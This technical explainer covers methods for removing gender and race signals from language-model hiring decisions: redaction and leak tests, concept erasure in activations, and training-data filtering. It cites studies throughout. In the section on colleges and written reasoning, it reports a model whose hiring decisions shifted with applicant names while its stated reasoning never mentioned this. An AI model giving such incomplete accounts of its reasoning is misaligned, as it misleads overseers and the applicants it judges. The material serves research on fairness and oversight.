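| On Sundays I captain the ladies' bowls team. | On Sundays I captain the [GENDER] bowls team. | Captains a bowls team. | Perhaps an older person |

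The masked version still suggests a woman, because it mentions the secretarial course and the years at home, but it no longer shows that she has managed staff for long enough. The rewrite keeps both facts the rule needs, though "secretarial" and "22 years" are still proxy cues. A fixed form would say "Office qualification: yes" and "Five or more years managing staff: yes", which reveals very little about her gender and shows only that she is not very young.

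### Measuring the leak

The employer can use a leak test, in which a separate model tries to guess the attribute from the redacted text, to measure what a model could infer from hundreds of letters. Reading one letter is a poor way to judge this.

1. Collect a few hundred applications, real or invented, for which the employer knows the applicant's gender. Half should be from men and half from women.
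2. Redact them exactly as in normal use.
3. Give each one to a model that took no part in the redaction, in a new session, and have it answer "man" or "woman".
4. Compare the share of correct guesses with 50 percent, the share expected by chance.

If the model guesses correctly 70 percent of the time, the input still contains the signal. With 200 applications, the 95 percent interval around that figure runs from about 64 to 76 percent, well above the 50 percent expected by chance. With only 20 applications, the result would be much weaker evidence, because random guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6 percent of the time.

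The test needs equal numbers of applications from men and women. If 80 percent came from men, a model that always answered "man" would be right 80 percent of the time without learning anything from the text. The same test works for age if the employer sorts applicants into two equal groups, such as those above and below the median age.

A score far below chance also reveals the attribute. If the guesser is right only 30 percent of the time, reversing its answers gives 70 percent accuracy. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026) investigate a related problem, in which rewriting misleads the guesser into confident wrong answers instead of hiding the attribute. A rewrite that makes women look like men would not help an employer, because the deciding model could react to the false impression as it would to a true one.

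A model's failure to guess the withheld attribute does not prove that the text no longer reveals it, because the model may not know what to look for. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous job profiles, each under 40 different names. The researchers then removed the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies could still tell whether the original name was male or female in 82.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 67 percent of those from the small model Qwen3-8B.

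The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for "specialist" that the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann* and Gemini *Profi*. The classifier learned this pattern from labelled examples, though few readers would take *Fachkraft* as a sign that the applicant is a woman. The classifier did little better than chance at telling German from Turkish names.

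The employer should therefore train a classifier of this kind, as well as asking a model to guess, and test it on applications that were not in its training data. Leininger and colleagues also put all the résumés from each profile in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising the profile.

### When the redactor makes mistakes

The models in that study were writing résumés, but a model that redacts an application after reading the applicant's name might choose its words in the same way. The employer can reduce this risk by using code to delete the name and date of birth before the rewriting model sees the letter. That won't work for a hardship story, because the model has to read the story to find the facts in it.

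To test whether such a story sways the redactor, the employer can give it counterfactual pairs of letters, identical except for the story, and compare the redacted versions. The two versions in each pair should state the same admissible facts. If they differ more than two redactions of the same letter do, the story is influencing the redactor, and the text passed to the deciding model won't show why.

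Tone is harder to remove than a name because it is spread through the whole text. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite 2,000 Amazon reviews to hide whether the customer was pleased, while keeping everything else. A classifier could identify the sentiment of 88.5 percent of the original reviews. In the best case, when GPT-4 first listed the parts that conveyed sentiment and then rewrote the review, this fell to 75.7 percent, still far above the chance level of 50 percent. The classifier could identify the type of product as well as before, so the rewrites kept at least some of the other content.

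Human editors did no better. The classifier was right about 80 percent of the time on the 152 reviews they rewrote, though the small sample makes this figure imprecise. GPT-4 is an old model, but the human result suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the text. "The battery died after two days" is both a fact about a camera and a complaint, and no rewrite can remove the complaint and keep the fact. The same is true of an applicant's account of losing her job.

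The opposite mistake is to remove too much. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured both leakage and lost accuracy in transcripts of calls between companies and investors. GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. Researchers often hide the company's name in such work, in case the model remembers what happened. The paper compared the original transcripts with two anonymised versions. For one, a program replaced names, dates, numbers and similar details with placeholders. For the other, a language model masked the text. If a second model could still identify the company or the date, the first model paraphrased the text, for up to three rounds.

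| Version of the transcript | Company names a model could still guess (%) | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not hidden | 6.1 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased | 9.0 | 4.9 |

The last column shows how strongly the model's estimate was related to actual downgrades. Both forms of anonymisation weakened that relationship by a fifth or more. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so the original version's advantage is unlikely to come from the model remembering outcomes. The placeholders were much less effective than paraphrasing at hiding the names, and they lost at least as much useful information.

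A name and a number can change what a sentence means. An announcement of 10,000 redundancies probably signals deeper trouble at a failing retailer, but it may be a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look identical. Wu and colleagues had the model rate ten risk factors and quote its evidence for each. They attributed about 40 percent of the loss to the model citing different evidence, or none, after anonymisation. The other 60 percent arose when it cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. Checking that every relevant sentence survives redaction would therefore miss more than half of the loss.

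Mullins reported better results for a similar loop of masking and paraphrasing, called entity neutering, on more than 500,000 financial news articles. Language models then identified the company no more often than chance. They found the same sentiment in the original and rewritten articles more than 90 percent of the time, and the sentiment from each version predicted share returns about equally well. But this comparison covers only articles in which the models failed to identify the company, and judging whether news is good or bad may take less context than forecasting a downgrade.

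Wu and colleagues also propose measuring how much a model's score for each document changes when the document is anonymised, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. In their data, the anonymised score predicted downgrades less well when the change was large. An employer could have a person check applications whose scores change a lot, but it could not treat every large change as an error, because removing a real bias also changes the score. Changed-evidence tests are easier to interpret. If an applicant with two years of experience gets the same decision as one with six, the redaction has probably removed a fact the rule needs.

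### Proxy cues that survive

Even error-free redaction may leave details that seem harmless individually. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Models could then infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly.

Gemini 3 Flash inferred gender more accurately with each type of detail that Tan and colleagues added. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies too. An employer that deleted only the hobbies would still leave a strong signal of gender.

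Ethnicity was almost fully recoverable from languages alone, but deleting the languages line may not be enough to hide it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. The models still identified the applicant's background 76 percent of the time from sentences about community work and interests. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models. Testing for leaks with one model may therefore miss what another can infer.

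The two studies differ on whether such leaks change decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each résumé with a copy that lacked the additions. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Chance would produce some difference between the best and worst of eight groups, but the order was fairly consistent across models, with Chinese men usually first and Indian and Malay applicants towards the bottom. Chen and Xiao found that scores for minority applicants and their Anglo counterparts differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

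Part of the disagreement may come from the cues, since Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotyped ones and included languages. The method of comparison can also create a false appearance of bias. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, but the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Forced choice does not explain the Singapore result, because ties were allowed there.

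A leak is therefore a reason to test the decisions, and the best test is to run counterfactual pairs through the whole process, including the redactor. If the remaining cues change decisions, the employer can redact further. *AURA*, a system from Northeastern University, builds the leak test into redaction. One component tries to infer private attributes from each possible rewrite, another checks how much useful content is left, and the system uses both scores to choose a version. It was designed for a harder problem, in which a model can search the web and combine faint clues to identify a person.

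For most jobs, it would be simpler to remove the section on hobbies and volunteering, but the employer has to remove it from every résumé. In Chen and Xiao's forced comparisons, models chose a résumé with such a section over the same résumé without one 65 percent of the time, even when the section contained no ethnic cue.

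## Removing the signal from the model's internal representations

An employer that cannot delete every clue to an applicant's gender from a CV can try to change how the model uses the clues. Concept erasure edits the vectors that the model computes from the prompt, without changing the prompt itself. If a name, a college and a hobby all shift those vectors in a similar way, one edit can cancel the effect of all three.

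### Attributes as directions

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each computing new vectors from the previous ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. Each token's vector has 768 numbers in BERT, an early language model from Google, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. It helps to picture each vector as a point in space.

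Suppose an employer records a model's activations for a thousand CVs with women's names, then for the same CVs with men's names. The two sets of activations will overlap, but their averages will probably differ. The line between the averages gives a direction, and an activation's position along it is a clue to the applicant's gender. Researchers have found that models represent many concepts in roughly this way.

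Let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The position of an activation v along it is the dot product ⟨v, u⟩, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The *affine edit* moves every activation to the same neutral position b along u and leaves the rest of the vector as it was:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

In a two-dimensional example with u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (5, 0) and b = 2, the position of v along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is 1 more than the neutral position b. Subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) from v gives v′ = (4.4, −0.8), whose position along u is 4.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2. Every other activation also ends up at 2, so position along u no longer carries any information about the applicant.

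A cruder edit, zero ablation, sets the position to 0 instead of b. It would turn (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4). If the model's activations normally lie around 2 in this direction, a value of 0 may be unlike what the later layers usually receive. In preliminary tests for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that zero ablation worked on two open models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the affine edit instead.

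### Estimating the direction and the neutral position

Karvonen and Marks estimated u and b from two groups of inputs that differ in the attribute:

1. Run the model on both groups and record the activations at every token.
2. Average the activations of each group, which gives r₊ and r₋.
3. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is u.
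4. Set b halfway between ⟨r₊, u⟩ and ⟨r₋, u⟩.

If the averages are (3.5, 3) and (0.5, −1), and both coordinates vary equally, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 4.5 and −0.5 along u, so b is 2, as in the example above. The edit moves both averages to (2, 1).

Karvonen and Marks repeated this for race and gender in every layer, then applied the edits at every token. They drew their two groups from hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. The difference between the two groups' averages includes everything that differs between them. Christian and Mazor found unplanned differences in wording between demographic groups in that dataset, so the estimated directions may contain more than race and gender.

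### What equal averages guarantee

In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published a theorem about the case in which the group averages coincide, along with an erasure method called LEACE. Let X be the activation for a random input and Z the class it belongs to, such as "man" or "woman". No linear classifier can predict Z from X better than a constant guess if and only if

E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class j

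Activations are *linearly guarded* exactly when the average activation is the same in every class. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation. If men and women have the same average activation, the classifier gives both groups the same average score.

LEACE meets this condition with the edit

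x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part that varies with the class, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. Of all the edits of this form that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

Karvonen and Marks's edit does not have this guarantee. Dividing by the standard deviations can tilt u away from the line between the two averages, so the edit can remove only part of the difference. They judged the edit by the model's decisions instead.

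Even perfect linear guarding can leave a signal that a nonlinear rule can detect. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every point in the first class and −1 for every point in the second, so a simple nonlinear rule tells them apart perfectly.

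In the theorem, "better than a constant guess" is measured by a loss such as log loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, and not by the share of correct answers. A linear classifier that uses x + y − 1 as its log-odds for the first class gets three of the four points right, for an accuracy of 75 percent. But it is so confident in its wrong answer for (−1, −1) that its average log loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50 percent".

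### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring tests

Language models were already making hiring recommendations when Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in realistic prompts. They varied the name and pronouns on more than 100 real résumés of IT workers to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model, acting as a screener, had to say whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fair hiring.

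With a plain prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four wordings of the instructions, was 2 percentage points or less in all seven models. When Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, the gap rose to 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B, 8.9 in Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 in GPT-4o. With individual wordings, it reached 15 points.

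The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the latter usually by a smaller margin. They were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the careers page's language about diversity, which suggests that this language was not the main cause. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, Gemini's gap nearly vanished. Karvonen and Marks say that reasoning eliminated the bias, but in their detailed results GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by 3.8 points. They then told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gemini's gap returned to about 7 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 2–3 points to about 8.

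The acceptance rates suggest why the plain tests found so little bias. The four open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of applicants in those tests, so few applicants were close enough to rejection for a name to change the decision. When the prompt included the description of Meta, Mistral accepted 40 percent and Gemma-3 12B 54 percent, and these two had the largest gaps among the open models. The other two still accepted about 80 percent and had gaps of 2 and 4 points. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of applicants even in the plain test. But an employer that tests its model only on clearly qualified applicants could miss a large bias.

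The experiment also had no condition without an instruction, so we can't tell whether the instructions reduced the bias, increased it or had no effect. No wording was consistently best. Mistral's gap was 4 points with the wording that explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups and 13 to 15 with the others, but Gemini's gap with that same wording was 11.

### Colleges and written reasoning

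Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added a line to each saying the applicant was active in a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average, and the other two open models favoured them by 2 to 3 points.

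Colleges differ in prestige as well as in the racial makeup of their students, so this gap alone does not prove that the models were reacting to race. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that they were is that the edit, which used directions estimated from entirely different texts, cut the average gap to about 2 points in Gemma-3 12B and to 1 point or less in the other three models.

The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason for any decision. Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, changed its answer with the name. Some of those changes may have been chance, but the model's interview rates for Black and female applicants were 10 to 11 percentage points higher overall, and it never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

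In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" submitted the same résumé, which described a long career in military IT. Claude found Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected Baker partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

### What the edit changed

The table shows the effect of the affine edit when the prompt includes the description of Meta. The gaps are averages over the four instructions, in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

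| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Applicants accepted, before and after (%) | MMLU score, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 39.7 → 32.9 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5 → 67.0 | 73.2 → 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1 → 86.7 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 79.6 → 79.3 | 75.7 → 75.2 |

The edit kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every scenario, including those for gender and colleges. Nguyen and Tan had earlier roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but their method transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. In the later work, the directions came from invented scenarios and still worked on real résumés, which is much more promising for practical use.

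The averages make the edit look somewhat more effective than it was. Karvonen and Marks averaged signed gaps, so a bias towards white applicants under one instruction cancels a bias towards Black applicants under another. In Gemma-3 12B, the edited model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. An employer will use one prompt, so it should test the edit with that prompt.

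The edit reduced general ability slightly in three of the models and noticeably in Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points on MMLU. Gemma's acceptance rates also rose, from 48 percent for white applicants and 59 percent for Black applicants to 67 percent for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but if the edit had only removed the influence of race, one might expect a rate near the earlier two. Mistral's acceptance rate fell to slightly below its earlier rate for white applicants.

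Karvonen and Marks do not report a blinded baseline, which is how often the models accepted the same résumés with no name, pronoun or college. Without it, we can't tell whether these new rates are right. The edit clearly makes the models treat the groups more alike, but it may also have made one model more lenient and another stricter, as some instructions to ignore such signals did in other experiments.

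### Erasing what a nonlinear classifier can find

Removing the signal from the four points in the earlier example requires a method that compares whole distributions instead of averages. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate would work, because both classes would then have the same values, 1 and −1. But this would discard the vertical coordinate, which the model may have used for something else.

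*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) searches for projections of this kind with a method called LEOPARD. It keeps a chosen number of directions, such as 150 of BERT's 768, and training selects them to make the distributions of activations for men and women as similar as possible. The best version first removes the linear signal with a form of LEACE, which guarantees protection against linear classifiers. Protection against nonlinear classifiers has no such guarantee and depends on how similar the distributions become in training.

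*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that is not restricted to projections. It trains a series of small neural networks to reshape the activations. Each step reduces HSIC, a measure of the statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no classifier could recover the attribute from the activations. But training uses an estimate of HSIC from a limited sample, and a low estimate does not prove that the true value is zero.

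The newest of the three methods, from October 2026, is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e to turn an activation x into an erased version z = e(x). A decoder d receives z together with the true attribute c and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

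‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets how much erasure counts compared with accurate rebuilding. Because the decoder is told the attribute, z does not need to contain it, but z must contain everything else. With the four points, the encoder can keep just the horizontal coordinate. The decoder sets the vertical coordinate equal to it for one class and to its negative for the other, and so rebuilds every point exactly.

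Simai and colleagues prove that if rebuilding is perfect and z is independent of the attribute c, then z retains as much information about the activation x as any erased version could. The proof assumes that each activation combines the attribute with other content that is statistically independent of it. This is rarely true of hiring data, where work history, for example, often differs between men and women. When they gradually broke this assumption in a simulation, erasure still succeeded, and the information lost was the content tied to the attribute. Training also may not achieve the perfect rebuilding and independence that the theorem requires.

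### The cost in task accuracy

All three teams tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. The aim is to change BERT's vector for each biography so that a classifier can predict the occupation from it but not the gender. The table shows the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers trained on the vectors after erasure. A classifier that always guessed the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time.

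| Vectors | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 80.0 | – |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 | Linear guarding, from the LEACE step |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 | Linear guarding, from the LEACE step |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56 | about 56 | Full independence if the true HSIC is zero |
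| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 | Full independence if the true HSIC is zero |
| Autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 | Full independence and the least possible loss, under ideal conditions |

The figures for the original vectors and LEOPARD come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest come from Simai and colleagues. Each team trained its own classifiers, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Simai and colleagues also ran Obliviator themselves to compare it with their own method, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison yet. If the results hold, the autoencoder loses about 6 points of occupation accuracy, while the other methods lose 14 or more.

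Some loss may be unavoidable. Most nurses in such data are women, for example, so a vector that encodes "nurse" also carries information about gender. But Akbari and colleagues argue that much of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information. When they applied Obliviator to vectors from the more capable DeepSeek-LLM-7B and used the occupation labels, occupation accuracy fell only mildly. The loss was greater when the data used for erasure were unbalanced, as in a test on tweets where most of the happy ones were in African-American English and most of the sad ones were not.

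Near-complete erasure does not make predictions equally accurate for women and men. Before erasure, the rate at which a classifier correctly identified people's occupations typically differed by 15.6 percentage points between women and men. LEOPARD with 50 directions reduced the accuracy of predicting gender almost to chance, but still left a difference of 8.2 points. If the vectors carry no trace of gender, a classifier has to predict "nurse" for the same share of men as of women, even though a far larger share of women are nurses, so it tends to make different kinds of mistakes for each group.

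These results may also not transfer to a chatbot that screens applicants. In Bias in Bios, each biography becomes a single vector, which goes to a small separate classifier. A language model that reads a résumé has a vector for every token in every layer, and later layers can recover the applicant's gender from any vectors the edit missed. Of these methods, only Karvonen and Marks's simple edit has results on hiring decisions by language models.

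Simai and colleagues tried using their decoder during text generation to make a model less toxic. Repeatedly replacing whole activations would have let small reconstruction errors accumulate, so they added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for "non-toxic" and "toxic" to the activations. This halved toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent.

### Erasure without attribute labels

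Each of these methods needs examples labelled with the attribute, but an employer may not know its applicants' ethnicity or may prefer not to record it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with text that people had written about themselves.

Shao and colleagues used data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to predict whether other users found an answer helpful. An older method, SAL, finds and removes the directions in which the answers' vectors vary most closely with an attribute label. Their version, H-SAL, replaces the label with the vector of the answer writer's "About me" text. These texts often hint at where someone lives, how senior they are and what they studied, so one edit can reduce several biases.

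The table shows four of the twenty combinations of site and attribute, averaged over three models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between groups in how often a classifier recognises a helpful answer. Task accuracy is in brackets, and guessing would score 50 percent.

| Site and attribute | No erasure | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with "About me" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 (67.4) | 3.4 (66.8) | 2.0 (65.1) |
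| Mathematics, country | 9.7 (61.0) | 7.1 (60.9) | 4.2 (57.1) |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 (58.8) | 11.6 (59.1) | 10.4 (58.1) |
| English, engagement on the site | 9.6 (63.6) | 3.6 (62.2) | 6.5 (61.7) |

H-SAL did as well as SAL or better in most combinations, which is surprising because it never sees the attribute. However, H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only a few. The number of directions alone does not explain the result, since removing 50 random directions changed little. But H-SAL's edit was stronger and usually reduced accuracy more. On the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 57.1 percent, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

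The results for gender were poor. Shao and colleagues attribute this to small initial gaps, but the gap on Super User was among the largest in the study, and neither method reduced it much. They also inferred gender by matching display names against lists of British baby names, which produces noisy labels.

The "About me" texts also contain admissible facts. One user mentions a degree in linguistics, which may well be why their answers about English are good. An edit that removes everything associated with such texts can remove real evidence of expertise along with the clues to nationality. H-SAL doesn't need labels to erase information, but Shao and colleagues needed them to check whether the erasure had worked.

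### What a failed probe proves

Researchers usually check erasure with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict an attribute from a model's vectors. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors still contain the attribute, but a failed probe doesn't prove the attribute is gone, because a different type of classifier or more training data might still recover it.

How well a method appears to work can depend on the probe used to test it. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, on Bias in Bios and recovered gender with 56.4 percent accuracy, about 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues tried several kinds of nonlinear probe on similar BERT vectors and reported the most successful. Their comparison included KRaM, and even with the best of the earlier methods, probe accuracy was about 8 points above chance. The teams used their own versions of the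 methods, which may account for some of the difference, but a developer who tries a single weak probe is likely to overestimate how much of the signal was erased.

A low average can also hide a serious leak for a few people. If the erased vectors revealed gender with certainty for 5 percent of biographies and not at all for the rest, a probe would be right about all of the 5 percent and 53.5 percent of the others, or 55.8 percent overall. That is close to the score of the best methods in the table, so their results could mean that a faint trace of gender remains in every biography or that the erasure failed completely for one person in twenty.

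An employer that wants fair interview decisions needs them to stay the same across counterfactual pairs and close to the blinded baseline. It doesn't strictly need a probe to fail, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

Probes are still useful for finding where an edit fails. The developer should train several kinds, including nonlinear ones, with the same precautions as in a leak test on redacted text. Probing the layers after the edit can show whether the model has reconstructed the attribute. Removing the same number of random directions, as Shao and colleagues did, shows whether a change in the decisions comes from erasing the attribute or from damaging the model.

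### Access to the model's weights

To apply the affine edit, a developer has to read the activations while the model is running and overwrite them before the next layer uses them. Anyone running the model's weights on their own machines can do this. The edit adds very little computation, only one dot product and one subtraction per attribute for each token in each layer.

A company that uses a model over the internet normally sends text and gets text back, so it can't read or edit the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could apply their edit only to the four open models. A customer of a closed model can redact the signal from the input or instruct the model to ignore it, but only the provider can edit the activations.

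A partial exception is that some providers sell *embeddings*, single vectors that each summarise a text. LEACE, LEOPARD, Obliviator and the autoencoder need only these vectors and some labelled examples, so a customer could erase gender from the embeddings of its applicants' letters and train its own classifier on the result. The customer would lose the language model's ability to weigh an unusual application, and would need enough past decisions to train the classifier, which could learn any biases in them.

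Developers who train their own models have more options, including reward models designed to separate relevant features from spurious ones. An edit made for one model doesn't carry over to another, because the same direction can represent gender in one and something unrelated in the next. An employer that moves from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 has to re-estimate u and b, and the Gemma-3 results suggest that it should also remeasure how much the edit reduces performance.

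## Filtering the signal out of training data

Before training a model, when there are no activations to edit, a developer can remove text that would teach it an unwanted signal. This works well for specialised knowledge. Tone and prejudice are harder to filter out, and some traits pass from one model to another through text in which no reader could detect them.

### The procedure

Suppose a company is training a customer-service model on a million forum posts and wants to leave out the inflammatory ones.

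1. Define the target. "Inflammatory" might mean posts that attack or demean people. The definition should cover hard cases, such as an angry complaint about a late parcel or a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.
2. Label a sample. If 1 percent of posts are inflammatory, 1,000 random posts will contain only about ten, so the labellers should also search for likely examples. They need a separate random sample for measuring errors.
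3. Train a classifier on the labels, or prompt a language model with the definition, so that every post gets a score.
4. Choose the score above which a post counts as inflammatory.
5. Remove the posts above that threshold or have a model rewrite them neutrally.
6. Read samples of both the removed and the kept posts.

A classifier may miss target material in kinds of text that its labelled sample lacks. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*, nearly all of their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also had it label about 75,000 web documents.

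### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 of the million posts are inflammatory, and the filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It removes 9,000 inflammatory posts and 19,800 harmless ones (2 percent of 990,000), and leaves 1,000 inflammatory posts in the data. More than two-thirds of the removed posts are harmless, because harmless posts outnumbered inflammatory ones 99 to 1. The inflammatory share of the data falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

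Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the filter above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Inflammatory posts caught (%) | Harmless posts flagged (%) | Inflammatory posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Inflammatory posts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 0.5 | 7,000 | 4,950 | 3,000 |
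| Middle | 90 | 2 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 1,000 |
| Low | 98 | 8 | 9,800 | 79,200 | 200 |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one removes 800 more inflammatory posts, but also 59,400 more harmless ones, or about 74 for each inflammatory post. A company with plenty of text might accept that, but if it has only a few thousand posts about refunds, it could lose material it needs.

A second classifier that checks only the flagged posts can reduce the number of harmless posts removed. If it confirms 95 percent of the flagged posts that are inflammatory and 10 percent of those that are harmless, the company removes 8,550 inflammatory posts and 1,980 harmless ones. The second classifier processes less than 3 percent of the data, so it can be slower and more accurate.

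O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, passed without further checks. A trained classifier then scored the rest. On a test set, the list alone caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets, even though targets made up more than a third of the set. The two stages together added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

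The audit in step 6 needs different samples for removed and kept posts. About 31 percent of the removed posts are inflammatory, and a random sample of 400 would measure that share to within 5 percentage points. But a random sample of 1,000 kept posts would contain only one inflammatory post on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Reviewers should take a much larger random sample of the kept posts and also read posts that scored just below the threshold.

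### Whose writing the filter removes

Losing 2 percent of the harmless posts may matter little if the errors are spread evenly, but they might not be. For example, one group of users might write 5 percent of the harmless posts, in a dialect that the classifier often mistakes for hostility. If the filter flags 10 percent of their harmless posts and 1.6 percent of everyone else's, it still flags about 19,800 in total, but a quarter of those come from this group. The trained model will have seen less of their ordinary writing and may serve them worse.

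O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias in content moderation as a known difficulty of filtering, citing earlier work that includes *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), by Xu and colleagues. Filters may also remove posts by people describing abuse they have suffered, because those posts may repeat the abusive words.

The company can check for this by taking 500 harmless posts from each group, as judged by people, and counting how many the filter flags. In the example, it would find about 50 in one group and 8 in the other. A single error rate for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

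### How well filtering removes knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They then tested the models on questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The strong filter used only the list of terms and removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. A milder version added the classifier in the last stage of training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score about 25 percent on all three tests.

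| Training data | Weapons-related questions, options shown | Weapons-related questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter, then classifier in the last stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they could not see the answer options, but they still did better than chance when they could. A further 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the filtered knowledge. Safeguards added after training broke down more than ten times sooner.

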